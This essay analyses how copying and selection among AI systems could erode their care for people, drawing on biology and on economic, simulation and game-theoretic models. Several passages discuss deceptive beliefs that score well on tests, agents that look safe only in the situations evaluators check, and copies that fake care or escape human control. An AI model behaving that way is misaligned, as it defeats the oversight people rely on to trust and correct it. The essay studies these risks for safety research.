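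Emulations and AIs differ most in where their care comes from. The maker of an emulation can look for a kind person to scan, and the copy will start with that person's kindness. An AI developer has to produce care through training and then check that it is there. Saving the trained AI preserves a caring disposition only if the training worked.

### Short and long chains of copying

Suppose that each act of copying has a 1% chance of removing a copy's care for people, and that nothing restores it. A copy made directly from the original still cares 99% of the time. If each copy is instead made from the one before, the chance that the nth copy still cares is

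0.99ⁿ

For the hundredth copy, this is about 37%. Averaged over all hundred copies in the chain, it is about 63%, compared with 99% if the operator makes all of them from the original.

A body cannot make all its cells directly from the first one, because a cell divides only in two. Derényi and Szöllősi (2017), in *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism*, point out that producing N cells from one founder takes at least log₂(N) successive divisions along the longest line of descent, or about 20 for a million cells. They show that a tissue that keeps replacing its cells throughout life can come within about two divisions of this minimum if it has enough layers and the cells nearest the root divide most slowly.

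If AI copies multiplied by doubling, the copies furthest from the original in a fleet of a million would be 20 copyings away from it and would still care 82% of the time. But the original could instead produce 1,000 intermediate copies, each of which produced 1,000 workers. Each of the million workers would then be only two copyings from the original and would still care 98% of the time.

Resets also interrupt selection. For example, a fleet freshly made from the original might be 1% selfish. If the copies then copy themselves with the same 1% error rate, and caring copies leave 5% fewer successors than selfish ones, about 13% of the fleet is selfish after ten rounds. If the operator then deletes the fleet and starts again from the original, the selfish share drops back to 1%. Without resets, selfish copies become the majority after about 31 rounds, and after 100 rounds only about 1% of copies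 still care.

### Eggs, sperm and queens

Many animals separate the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, from the cells that do the body's work. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, write that in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the two cells that will give rise to all eggs and sperm are distinct after only four divisions. If researchers remove the cells that form the germ line, the embryo develops normally but has no eggs or sperm as an adult, because its other cells cannot replace the missing ones. Once the two kinds of cell are separate, a body cell can pass on its genes only by helping the germ line.

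The next generation also starts from a single cell, which exposes to selection any selfish mutations that do get into the germ line. Selfish cells can live off cooperative ones in a mixed body, but a body that grows from one selfish cell has only selfish cells and tends to lose out to other bodies.

Because tumours usually die with their hosts, they also have little time to evolve. Howe and colleagues note that cancer cells can acquire simple adaptations, such as spreading more easily, but never the complex ones that take many generations of selection. Regular deletion would similarly give a selfish AI lineage little time to get better at avoiding detection.

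Bodies protect the genes in the germ line especially well. Milholland, Dong and colleagues (2017) found in *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice* that fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, have a mutation rate nearly a hundred times that of the germ line. An AI operator could likewise put far more effort into checking one original than into checking each of a million working copies.

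Insect colonies have a similar division between a queen and her workers. The biologist William Morton Wheeler called such colonies superorganisms in 1911, a century before Shulman applied the word to emulations. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, return to Wheeler's meaning, in which members belong to distinct castes and only some reproduce. In their model, each colony has one queen and her workers never breed, so every gene in the distant future descends from a queen. When the Price equation is applied to colonies instead of individuals, all selection is therefore in the first term, the covariance between a colony's fitness and its queen's trait. Selection favours whatever helps the colony reproduce, and biologists can treat the colony as a single organism.

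Workers' genes can still influence how the colony behaves. For selection to improve that behaviour, the queen must carry some of the same genes, but even very low relatedness between her and the workers is enough. Similarly, for selection to improve how an AI fleet behaves, the operator must judge an original by how its copies behave at work. This is easy when the copies closely resemble their original.

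Twyman and Gardner's result fails if workers breed or the colony has several queens. They say biologists have found one queen with a complete monopoly on reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants. Honeybees do not qualify, since a few workers' sons survive. By denying working copies permission to start other copies, an AI operator could come closer to a complete monopoly than most insects do.

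Whether a population is a superorganism depends on what its members are willing to do in Shulman's account, but only on who reproduces in Twyman and Gardner's. An operator who controls all copying can therefore create a population that meets Twyman and Gardner's criterion but not Shulman's.

### Imposing selection on groups from outside

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) discusses how groups become units of selection. This happens when a group produces offspring groups that resemble it. The group's parts then gradually lose their independence, as cells did when they became parts of bodies.

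Someone can impose this way of reproducing on groups that have not evolved it themselves. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, reports an experiment with red and green bacteria, in which the green grew faster. Researchers put an equal mixture into each of 60 wells. Every two days they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from small samples of each survivor. When they chose the survivors at random, green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 cycles. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both colours persisted, even though selection inside each well still favoured green.

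An operator who copies or discards whole fleets could hold back selfish AI copies in the same way. How well this works depends partly on what each new fleet starts from. Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, cut bacterial populations back every four days to between 1,000 and 100 million cells. Cheats became more common when he kept more cells. Restoring a whole fleet from a backup would bring back its selfish copies too, which an operator could avoid by restarting from one tested original.

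Such experiments may overstate the protection. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* points out that microbes can cooperate in several ways, but most studies have followed only one or a few. An AI operator who found that restored copies still cooperated with each other would likewise need to test separately whether they still cared about people.

### How changes get around a reset

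Restoring the original weights doesn't undo changes stored elsewhere. If a company reloads the weights every night but lets its agents keep a shared file of notes, each day's agents inherit the notes. An agent might write that customers rarely check a certain kind of refund, and the next day's agents would read this and act on it. If each day's editing has a 1% chance of introducing advice that overrides care, and nobody removes that advice, the file is no safer than a long chain of copies, each made from the last. Messages between agents can also carry such changes.

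Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, show that mixing can undo the benefit of restarting from single cells. They grew 16 populations of the bread mould *Neurospora crassa* for 31 rounds, starting each round from single-celled spores. In eight populations, the young colonies could fuse and share resources. The other eight came from a mutant that cannot fuse, so every spore grew into a separate colony. Spore production fell in all eight populations that could fuse, to about a third of its original level on average, but did not change significantly in those that could not.

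Cheats caused the decline. They put less into shared growth and produced few spores when grown alone, about 64 times fewer than the ancestor in one case. When they fused with cooperative colonies, they did well at those colonies' expense. Because the two sets of populations came from different strains, Bastiaans and colleagues also tested three of the evolved types against a nearly identical ancestor with which they could not fuse. Most of the cheats' advantage disappeared. They still did better than expected from their poor growth alone, possibly because they fed on material that leaked from their neighbours. After ten more rounds, however, cooperative types survived in seven of the eight populations.

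Animals have the same weakness when their bodies mix. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* can fuse, and Howe and colleagues describe strains that then stop helping to build the shared body and survive only in its blood-borne stem cells and reproductive organs. A few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams have outlived their hosts by spreading from one animal to another, and some have since evolved ways to evade their hosts' defences.

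Closing every such route would mean that agents lose their notes each night and have to learn the same things again, which is Hanson's objection in another form. AI developers can combine what many copies learned separately by training one new model on records of their work, an option nature mostly lacks. But this lets working copies influence the next original. If selfish copies produce the most impressive records, the new original may learn selfishness from them.

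Complete separation may not always be necessary. Many animals have no separate germ line and often reproduce by splitting or budding, so they can go a long time without passing through a single-cell stage. For decades, laboratories have kept a strain of flatworm that reproduces only by splitting, and it seems to function as well as its relatives that reproduce sexually. Howe and colleagues caution that biologists have little data on selection between cells in such animals.

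### When the original is at fault

Copying from one original makes the copies alike, including in their faults. Suppose an operator needs 1,000 copies. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being selfish, about 10 of them will be, and the other 990 can watch for those 10. If the original itself has a 1% chance of being selfish and copying is perfect, the average number of selfish copies is still 10, but the actual number will be either none or 1,000. Hinton hopes that good AI mothers would control a rogue one, but if all 1,000 copies are selfish, there are no caring ones to do so.

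Operators also have to replace the original when they add abilities or fix mistakes. Each new original is made from the previous one, so care can still be lost over successive updates, but testing can make this much less likely. If each update has a 1% chance of removing care, then without testing, care has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 updates. If testers catch nine out of ten harmful updates and go back to the previous original each time, the chance of care surviving 100 accepted updates rises to about 90%.

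Selection can also act inside the protected line. In *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025) sequenced sperm from men aged 24 to 75. Sperm gained about 7.6 times fewer single-letter mutations per year than blood for the same amount of DNA. But mutations in 40 genes were more common than chance would explain, because they helped the stem cells that produce sperm outgrow their neighbours. Most of these genes are linked to developmental disorders or a higher risk of cancer in children. Neville and colleagues estimate that 3–5% of sperm from middle-aged and older men carry a disease-causing mutation, and that selection makes such mutations two to three times as common as they would otherwise be.

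A developer could create the same kind of competition by training several candidates for the next original and keeping the one that earns the most. If less caring candidates tend to earn more, this selection removes care from the originals, and so from every copy made from them.

### Rivals, and loyalty to whom

Resetting copies to the saved original stops selection within a fleet but not between fleets. If a caring fleet grows 5% less each round than an uncaring rival, its share of all copies shrinks, just as the share of caring copies does inside a mixed fleet. This happens even if every copy in the caring fleet still cares as much as the original did.

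Shulman expects this competition to put pressure on the originals as well. If a software change made emulations more productive but risked altering their values, groups that refused it could fall below subsistence, so the others would probably accept the risk. He suggests that superorganisms might escape this pressure by agreeing to limit competition. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which could send only short public messages and would regularly be reset to their saved states. A country could then admit inspectors without fearing they would later use what they learned against it.

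The same methods would make oppression easier. Shulman points out that a government could staff its police and army with billions of copies of one loyal mind, perhaps one for every other resident, and replace them before their loyalty weakened. This could protect a liberal constitution or keep a totalitarian government in power permanently. He recommends choosing and testing early emulations for benevolence, since later groups may keep the values of the first ones.

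Copies that are loyal to their group will care about people only if the original's values include them. In one of Shulman's examples, a superorganism can destroy a rival in war by losing 90% of its own members. It may see that loss as little worse than routine deletion, because it can soon replace the members from saved states. It could not replace any people living among them.

Rainey raises a more speculative possibility, in which people become parts of the group. In his view, today's AI models persist and change through retraining but do not reproduce independently. But companies might store their routines and knowledge in AI systems that others could copy to start similar companies. Competition could then favour the combinations of company and AI that spread best, and those companies might keep only employees who followed the AI's routines. Rainey compares the people in such a company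 to mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and now supply energy to cells that the nucleus controls.

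## Two models in which an AI's values are seen imperfectly

An operator who makes every copy from one tested original can judge that original only by its behavior and earnings, neither of which measures care exactly. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study an economy in which firms judge machines by a slightly inaccurate record of what the machines have built. Selfish machines take over in this economy by being only slightly selfish. Jonathan Eicher later simulated a different error, in which harmful beliefs score well on tests.

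### An economy run by machines

In Ely and Szentes's economy, firms combine machines with electricity to produce output, which can become either goods for people or new machines. Machines last for one round, so the economy must use part of its output to replace them. Each firm buys one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software then decides how to divide the output.

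The software has a single setting, h. A machine first builds h new machines, each with a copy of its builder's software, and then uses the rest of its output to make goods for people. At h = 1, the efficient setting, it replaces itself exactly. If a machine produces 1.5 units of output, at h = 1 it builds one machine and makes half a unit of goods. If a copying error changes h to 1.01, it builds 1% more machines and makes 2% less for people. A machine with h above 1 is therefore a selfish type.

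People keep a lot of power in this economy. They own the firms and the electricity supply, and they can unplug any machine, so the setup resembles the human-directed breeding that Boudry and Friederich expect to keep AI safe. In *Interactive Alignment*, a study of agents that read each other's principles, Chassang (2026) notes that humans remain in charge in Ely and Szentes's model, but the production of goods collapses.

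Economists have a general reason to expect prices to prevent this. By the first welfare theorem, self-interested buyers and sellers in a competitive market reach an efficient outcome under certain conditions, meaning that nobody could have more without somebody else having less. Ely and Szentes ask whether the theorem still holds when machines copy their own software and decide what to produce.

### Prices when buyers can read the software

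If buyers can see a machine's setting, h, machines with different settings can sell at different prices. Suppose a machine sells for 1 if its setting is 1 or less, and for nothing if its setting is higher. Competition has reduced the profit on an efficient machine to zero. A firm that owns a more selfish machine gets fewer goods from the same electricity, plus some new machines that nobody will pay for, so it would lose money by running the machine at full power. The firm therefore gives the machine less electricity, and the machine cannot build more than one copy of itself. As a result, a few selfish machines never outgrow the efficient ones.

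Visible software makes this protection possible, but buyers must also pay less for selfish machines. Ely and Szentes also describe an equilibrium in which every machine costs 1 whatever its setting. Firms are then indifferent between selling goods and selling machines, so they give selfish machines full power, and those machines spread.

If buyers can't see the software at all, all machines sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. Only two equilibria are possible. In one, all machines are efficient, but any machine with h above 1 can invade. In the other, machines build only machines, and each produces just enough to replace itself. People then consume nothing, and machines and electricity are worth nothing.

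That second equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. Each machine gets enough electricity for one unit of output, so being even more selfish would not get it extra copies. A machine that reserves some of its output for people builds less than one copy of itself, so its lineage dies out.

### The main theorem

Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between, where buyers cannot predict what software will do but can see something of its record. In their model, buyers see how many machines the seller's machine built, with a random error of at most *a* in either direction. An efficient machine builds one machine, so its readings range from 1 − *a* to 1 + *a*. All machines with readings in that range sell at the same price, because in equilibrium they are all efficient. Only a reading above 1 + *a* reveals that a machine is selfish.

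The theorem is that the efficient equilibrium is unstable for any nonzero a, however small. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce nothing but machines. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem.

To prove that the efficient equilibrium is unstable, Ely and Szentes assume the harshest possible treatment, in which buyers destroy all of a machine's copies whenever its reading exceeds 1 + a. The average number of copies that survive is then

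h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. This equals 1 for an efficient machine. If it is greater than 1 for some selfish machine, that machine spreads.

These figures are illustrative and do not come from Ely and Szentes. Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. The probability of exposing a machine that builds a fraction δ too many copies is then 50δ².

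| Extra copies built | Chance of exposure | Average surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.00495 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |

Buyers can easily deal with a machine that builds 10% too many copies, but a machine that builds only 1% too many gains more than it risks. Halving the excess halves the machine's advantage but cuts its chance of exposure to a quarter, so the gain always outweighs the risk when the excess is small enough.

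More accurate readings reduce the excess that gives an advantage but don't eliminate it. If the largest error falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the limit drops from about 2% to about 0.5%. More accurate readings also slow the takeover. With the larger error, a selfish machine can grow at most about 0.5% faster per round than an efficient one, so a lineage that starts as one machine in a million needs about 2,800 rounds to reach half the population. With the smaller error, it needs about 11,000. Ely and Szentes prove which equilibria can last, but not how the economy would move from one to the other or how long that would take.

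### What the theorem needs

The proof depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the errors have a continuous probability density, so those close to the maximum are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely instead, a machine that built 1% too many copies would have a 5% chance of exposure, and buyers could keep the economy efficient by destroying exposed machines. If errors had no upper limit, as with a bell curve, an efficient machine could produce any reading, so no reading would count against a machine and buyers would have no defence.

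The proof also requires deviations to be small. In the illustration, only machines with an excess below about 2% can spread. Boudry and Friederich point out that changes between AI systems are often large, which would help buyers. But users and agents also make many small edits to instructions and memory files, and some of these could reduce care only slightly.

A more questionable assumption is that buyers ignore all readings within the normal range, which a regulator need not do. In the illustration, suppose a regulator destroys the copies of every machine with a reading above 1.09 instead of 1.10. This wastes about 0.5% of the copies that efficient machines build, but a selfish machine would now leave fewer surviving copies than an efficient one, however small its excess. Firms in a competitive market have no reason to impose this rule, because in equilibrium a machine with a reading of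 1.095 is certainly efficient and worth the full price. The theorem therefore limits only what prices can do, and a regulator who accepts some false alarms can do better.

Buyers in the model also see only one reading per machine. If they kept records of whole lineages, as Rana and Singh propose for AI agents, they could reduce the error by averaging the readings. With the errors in the illustration, an average of 400 readings from one lineage would typically be off by about 0.2%, so an excess of 1% would stand out while the lineage was still rare.

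Another assumption is that people cannot modify the software. If they could restore all machines from a saved efficient original every 100 rounds, a selfish lineage with a 0.5% advantage would grow only from one in a million to fewer than two in a million before each reset. Resets would therefore stop the slow invaders described in the theorem, provided the original is sound.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post on the 2023 draft, questions the draft's assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling all inputs doubles output. It argues that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. But rising costs would help only if they fell more heavily on selfish machines, since a selfish lineage only needs to grow faster than its competitors. The post also suggests offering machines better contracts, because the only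 strategy humans have in the draft is to destroy mutants when they detect them. Better contracts might work for AI agents that respond to rewards, but the machines in this model follow a fixed program.

Competition matters because no firm is large enough to affect prices. A firm whose machine builds an extra copy can sell it at the normal price, while the eventual loss of goods is spread over everyone. A single owner of the whole economy would bear all of that loss and have a reason to prevent it. Ordinary ownership doesn't protect people. They still own everything, but it earns them nothing, because in the stable equilibrium firms make no profit and the price of electricity is zero.

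### Judging acts instead of totals

Lo and Zhao are less pessimistic about imperfect observation. In their model, people try to restore helpful AI copies after a failure that affects a whole lineage. Suppose such failures happen in 2% of rounds, helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, and AI lineages cannot restore themselves. By their formula, selection favours some helpfulness if people restore more than about 86% of helpful copies and fewer than 14% of the others. Some helpfulness can therefore survive a fair number of mistakes, though even perfect judgement would sustain help from only 20% of copies.

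The two models differ in how the penalty depends on the size of the deviation. In Lo and Zhao's model, people judge each copy by what it did, so a lineage that helps 1% less often becomes less likely to be restored in 1% of cases. Smaller deviations therefore reduce the penalty and the gain at the same rate. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers check whether a total falls within the normal range, and a small excess almost always does. An operator who wants to catch small losses of care may therefore do better to check individual decisions, such as whether an agent granted a refund it owed, than to look for fleets with unusual averages.

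Small decisions can still be hard to judge. If an agent gives slightly worse advice in every conversation, no single conversation clearly shows a failure, so the operator must again compare averages.

### Beliefs that pass the test

In Lo and Zhao's reward model, people make random mistakes about copies. Testers can also make consistent mistakes, so that a harmful trait scores well every time. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines how such traits spread. In its simulation, an AI model is a collection of beliefs, meaning pieces of information that affect its behaviour. Each belief has a test signal, which is how much it raises or lowers the model's score, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in use.

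Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its test signal is positive and its true value is negative. The model need not intend to deceive anyone. For example, a habit of agreeing with users may please the people who rate the model's answers while leaving those users misinformed.

How common such beliefs are at the start depends on the correlation ρ between test signal and true value. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

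1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25% if the test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), about 17% at ρ = 0.5, about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero for a perfect test.

In each round, every model takes a test whose questions activate some of its beliefs, and its score F is the average signal of those beliefs. Its chance of being copied is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection, and true value has no direct effect on that chance. If one model scores 0.1 higher than another, it is about 11% more likely to be copied at β = 1 and about 4.5 times as likely at β = 15.

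Eicher compared several versions of this process. Copies either inherited their parent's beliefs exactly or had some replaced at random from a common pool. The test either stayed the same or changed to target deceptive beliefs that had become common. In some versions the testers also improved, so that ρ rose over time. Eicher ran 50 simulations for most settings.

### When deceptive beliefs take over

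In the simplest version, copying was exact and the test stayed the same. With ρ = 0, deceptive beliefs ended up as 35% of all beliefs, up from an expected 25% at the start. Selection had removed beliefs with poor test signals whether or not they did harm, so deceptive beliefs made up more of what remained. With ρ = 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. Even at ρ = 0.8, some deceptive beliefs became permanent, and which ones did so differed between runs.

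The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% across all values of β, the strength of selection, though populations settled much faster when selection was strong. If copies never change, selection can only spread one of the sets of beliefs that the first models had, along with any deceptive beliefs in that set.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs averaged 0.7 on both test signal and true value. Deceptive beliefs had the same average signal but an average true value of −0.7, so the signal could not be used to separate the two. Neutral beliefs were low on both. Deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population when their cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, and 55% when it supplied 50%. The models' average true value fell to about zero when the deceptive cluster supplied 30%.

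The rise from 10% to 32% probably overstates the effect of selection. Eicher counts any belief with a positive signal and a negative true value as deceptive, and some neutral beliefs fit that description, so more than 10% of beliefs were deceptive from the start. The result at 30% is more worrying and doesn't depend on this count. It shows that a population can do no good on average even when deceptive beliefs start as a minority.

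Mutation made test scores much less informative. With strong selection (β = 15), the average score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But in the runs with mutation, true value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15. A developer who watched only the scores would have seen a large improvement, although the models remained slightly harmful.

### Which remedies helped

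Eicher compared each remedy with a baseline that had exact copying, a fixed test and testers of constant ability. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs by itself left scores about the same and lowered average true value by 0.060. Eicher suggests the change may disrupt the population before it can adapt.

Better testers reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. True value rose by 0.048, though after correcting for the number of comparisons, this could be due to chance. Test scores fell by 0.101, which Eicher regards as economically destructive. But a lower score on a more accurate test may just mean that deceptive beliefs no longer raise the score. The drop would hurt a company only if customers judged it by the score.

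The best result came from combining tests that change, testers that improve, and mutation. True value rose by 0.122, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 percentage points, and scores did not change significantly. Eicher concludes that all three measures improved, but the results support this only for true value and deception. The combination probably worked because better testers made selection favour the right beliefs, and mutation supplied new beliefs to select. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so the changing tests may have contributed little.

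This is a simulation of abstract beliefs, not of real AI models. Each belief acts independently and all testers are alike. Eicher also improves the testers simply by raising ρ, but in practice the hard part is finding a test that tracks true value.

### Small losses and hidden ones

The two models call for different kinds of evidence. In Ely and Szentes's economy, the readings are right on average, so an operator who collects enough of them can find even a small loss of care. In Eicher's simulation, more of the same evidence would not help, because a deceptive belief raises the score every time. Repeating the test only makes testers more confident in a wrong judgement. They need a different source of evidence, such as what happened to the people who followed the AI's advice.

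*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* proves that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, selection favours both ability and deception. The suggested remedy is to base copying on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, but it wouldn't select for care, because an AI that neglected people could do equally well on the computing task.

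The test signals in Eicher's simulation are fixed, but selection can also favour variants that are harder to recognise. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when agents rewrite themselves, openly unsafe ones fail the test and safe ones lose some performance, so those that only look safe can leave the most copies. An agent can pass by looking safe in just the situations evaluators test, although they have to be right about how it would behave in every situation it might meet.

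The remedies therefore conflict. A stricter cut-off stops slightly selfish machines in Ely and Szentes's economy, but very strong penalties can favour copies that only look caring. In an example from Lo and Zhao, people misjudge 10% of honest copies. Real care reduces a copy's successors by 10%, faking care by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Truly caring copies then leave the most successors only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a flagged copy's successors. Below that range, openly selfish copies leave more, and above it fakers do, because testers never flag them.

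## The farming game, in which agents refuse to trade with the selfish

People control the firms in Ely and Szentes and the tests in Eicher, but Chassang removes them from the economy almost entirely. AI agents do all the work and decide who gets what it produces. People write only the agents' first constitutions, which are lists of principles the agents consult when making decisions. The constitutions then change, and the fastest-growing agents spread theirs.

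A selfish agent in this economy still cannot produce anything of value without a trading partner, so other agents can stop it from growing by refusing to trade with it. The farming game tests whether such refusals can keep a population caring for people when care always slows an agent's growth.

### Planting, trading and sharing

Half the agents run barley farms and half run hops farms. In each round, every farm plants a seed and harvests its crop. The game then pairs each barley farm with a random hops farm, and the two agents read each other's constitutions and decide whether to trade. If both agree, each gets beer in proportion to its harvest; otherwise, neither gets any. Finally, each farm chooses a share s of its beer to send to people and invests the rest in expansion.

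At the end of the round, a fixed number of farms close and new ones open. Each new farm inherits the constitution of an existing farm, chosen with probability proportional to what that farm invested. A farm that sends half its beer to people therefore leaves half as many successors as one that trades equally often and sends nothing. This loss is ten times the 5% of successors that a caring copy lost in the earlier examples.

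To analyse the game, Chassang sets every harvest to 1 and reduces each constitution to a type. Let μ(x) be the share of farms that are of type x. Let f(x) be the beer such a farm invests on average, which is 1 − s multiplied by its chance of a successful trade, and let F be the average of f over all farms. The replicator equation gives the change in each type's share:

dμ(x)/dt = μ(x) (f(x) − F)/F

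A type becomes more common if its farms invest more than the average farm. One unit of time is the average life of a farm. The equation describes only selection, so mutation must be added separately.

The selfish type sends people nothing and trades with anyone. Four other types matter most:

- An altruist shares its beer with people and trades with anyone.
- An enforcer shares, and refuses partners that don't share.
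- A norm enforcer shares, and refuses partners that don't share or whose trading rules are weaker than its own.
- A pragmatic norm enforcer acts like a norm enforcer when its type is common and like a selfish farm when its type is rare.

Altruists lose quickly to selfish farms. Suppose altruists share half their beer and 1% of farms are selfish. Every trade succeeds, so an altruist invests 0.5 and a selfish farm invests 1. The proportion of selfish farms at first grows by about 98% per farm lifetime, and they are the majority after about five lifetimes.

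### Why chains of enforcement unravel from the top

In a population of enforcers, a lone selfish farm finds nobody to trade with and dies out. If a farm shares but doesn't enforce, the enforcers trade with it as readily as with each other, because they check only whether it shares. Game theorists call such an agent a second-order free rider, because it cooperates but leaves the punishing to others.

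The free riders do no harm until they are common. When caring farms share half of their output, a rare selfish farm can invade once more than half of the population has stopped enforcing. The selfish farm then trades successfully more than half the time and invests everything it gets, while the caring farms trade nearly all the time but invest only half of what they get. Enforcers also fall behind altruists at that point, because they turn down trades that altruists accept.

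A second rule could require farms to refuse anyone who doesn't enforce the first. But then no farm checks for the second rule, and adding a third would leave that one unchecked instead. Chassang proves that this problem remains for chains of any finite length. Nobody refuses a partner for lacking the highest-level rule in the population, so a mutant without it trades at least as often and grows at least as fast. After the mutant appears, the population does not return to its former state, so it is not evolutionarily stable. Once the top rule has gone, the same argument applies to the rule below, and eventually to sharing itself. A population of only selfish farms, however, is stable. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) describes the same difficulty in human groups, where every added level of punishment leaves a new level of free riders.

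The theorem doesn't specify how fast a chain unravels. While everybody obeys the lower rules, a farm gains nothing by dropping the top one, so farms that drop it become more common only by chance. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) describes this drift among people who punish free riders. When no free riders are left, people who would punish them behave the same as people who wouldn't, and the willingness to punish can fade before free riders return. Leaving a few free riders in the population can help maintain cooperation, because they reveal who fails to punish.

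Another approach is to fund punishment in advance from a shared pool. Anyone can then see who has contributed, even when there is nobody to punish. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, studied such pools in populations whose members interact only with certain others. The pools lasted only if they also punished members who contributed to the common good but not to the pool, and did so severely enough to stop those members from prevailing. The change from failure to success was abrupt. A shared inspection service for AI agents might likewise need to penalise honest agents that refused to pay for it.

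### A rule that requires itself

A norm enforcer ends the chain with a single rule that refers to itself, which is to refuse to trade with any partner that lacks a similar rule. A farm that drops any of its principles, including this rule, loses all its trade with norm enforcers.

Suppose a fraction u of the farms are selfish and the rest are norm enforcers. A norm enforcer trades only when it meets another norm enforcer, so it invests (1 − s)(1 − u) on average. A selfish farm trades only when it meets another selfish farm, so it invests u. The norm enforcers grow faster if

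u < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

With half of output shared, norm enforcers survive only if less than one third of the farms are selfish. If 20% are selfish, norm enforcers invest 0.4 on average and selfish farms invest 0.2, and the selfish farms die out. If 40% are selfish, norm enforcers invest 0.3 and selfish farms invest 0.4, and the norm enforcers die out. Norm enforcers are therefore evolutionarily stable, because a small invasion of selfish farms fails, but a large invasion succeeds.

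The limit also depends on how much the carers give away, so designing agents to share more makes their care easier to displace. Norm enforcers that share 10% of their output can withstand invaders making up as much as 47% of the population, but those that share 90% can withstand only 9%.

Exclusion works through selection, which removes selfishness over many rounds, as with honeybee workers whose eggs never hatch. It doesn't deter selfish farms, because their principles determine what they do and they don't look ahead to future refusals.

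Henrich and Boyd were sceptical of solutions like this one. They wrote that infinite recursion "seems like a mathematical trick", and doubted that people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on for ever. The objection is weaker for agents with written constitutions, because a single sentence can require trading partners to have that same sentence, and a partner can check for it without waiting to see whom the other agent refuses.

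Their own solution uses conformity, the tendency to copy what is common. People also tend to copy what succeeds. In their model, conformity could sustain cooperation directly only if it made up more than half of the influence on what people copy, because cooperators lose something every time they cooperate. Punishers lose much less once defectors are rare. If people who intend to cooperate fail to do so 1% of the time, and punishers lose half as much as the people they punish, conformity needs only about 0.5% of the influence to keep punishers common. Occasions for punishing non-punishers are rarer still. At some level of punishment, even the slightest conformity is enough, and each stable level then keeps the one below it stable.

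AI agents could conform too, for example by revising their principles towards the most common ones. This would help care persist while most agents cared, but it would entrench selfishness if selfish agents became the majority.

### Repeated mutations in a small population

An evolutionarily stable population can recover from one small invasion. In a real population, though, mutants keep appearing, and enough of them could arise by chance to push the selfish share past one third. Chassang therefore also studies stochastic stability. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time a finite population spends in it over the long run stays above zero as mutations become very rare.

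Consider N farms, one of which closes and reopens in each step. Mutations are so rare that one type has always taken over before the next mutant appears. A single selfish mutant takes over a population of norm enforcers with probability

1/(2 − s)^(N−1)

and a single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability

((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1)

For ten farms that share half their output, the selfish mutant succeeds about 2.6% of the time. That is a poor chance, since a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage would succeed 10% of the time. But the lone norm enforcer succeeds only about 0.005% of the time, because it gives away half its beer and refuses almost every trade. If mutations in both directions are equally likely, the long-run share of time that the norm enforcers hold is

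(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

This comes to 1/513, or about 0.2%. A larger population makes the share smaller still, so norm enforcement is not stochastically stable.

The result gives the eventual balance but not the time needed to reach it. In a population of ten, about 38 selfish mutants must appear on average before one displaces the norm enforcers, and about 20,000 norm-enforcing mutants must then appear before one restores the norm. In a population of 100, each selfish mutant has only about a one in 3 × 10¹⁷ chance of displacing the norm enforcers. Over the very long run, norm enforcers would still prevail almost none of the time, but an operator with a large fleet and very few mutations might never see them displaced.

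### Care that depends on how many others care

Norm enforcers fail to recover because they stick to their principles even when they are rare. A pragmatic norm enforcer changes its behavior according to its type's share of the population. Below a first threshold, it acts exactly like a selfish farm, trading with everyone and sending people nothing. Between the first threshold and a second, higher threshold, it trades only with its own type but still sends people nothing. Above the second threshold, it also shares with people.

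Chassang proves that if pragmatic enforcers and selfish farms are the only types, the enforcers' long-run share is at least half in a population of any size. The proof requires the first threshold to be at least 50% and no higher than the second. The second must be at least 1/(2 − s), where s is the fraction of output the enforcers share, which comes to two thirds if they share half. Under these conditions, a pragmatic farm never grows more slowly than a selfish one.

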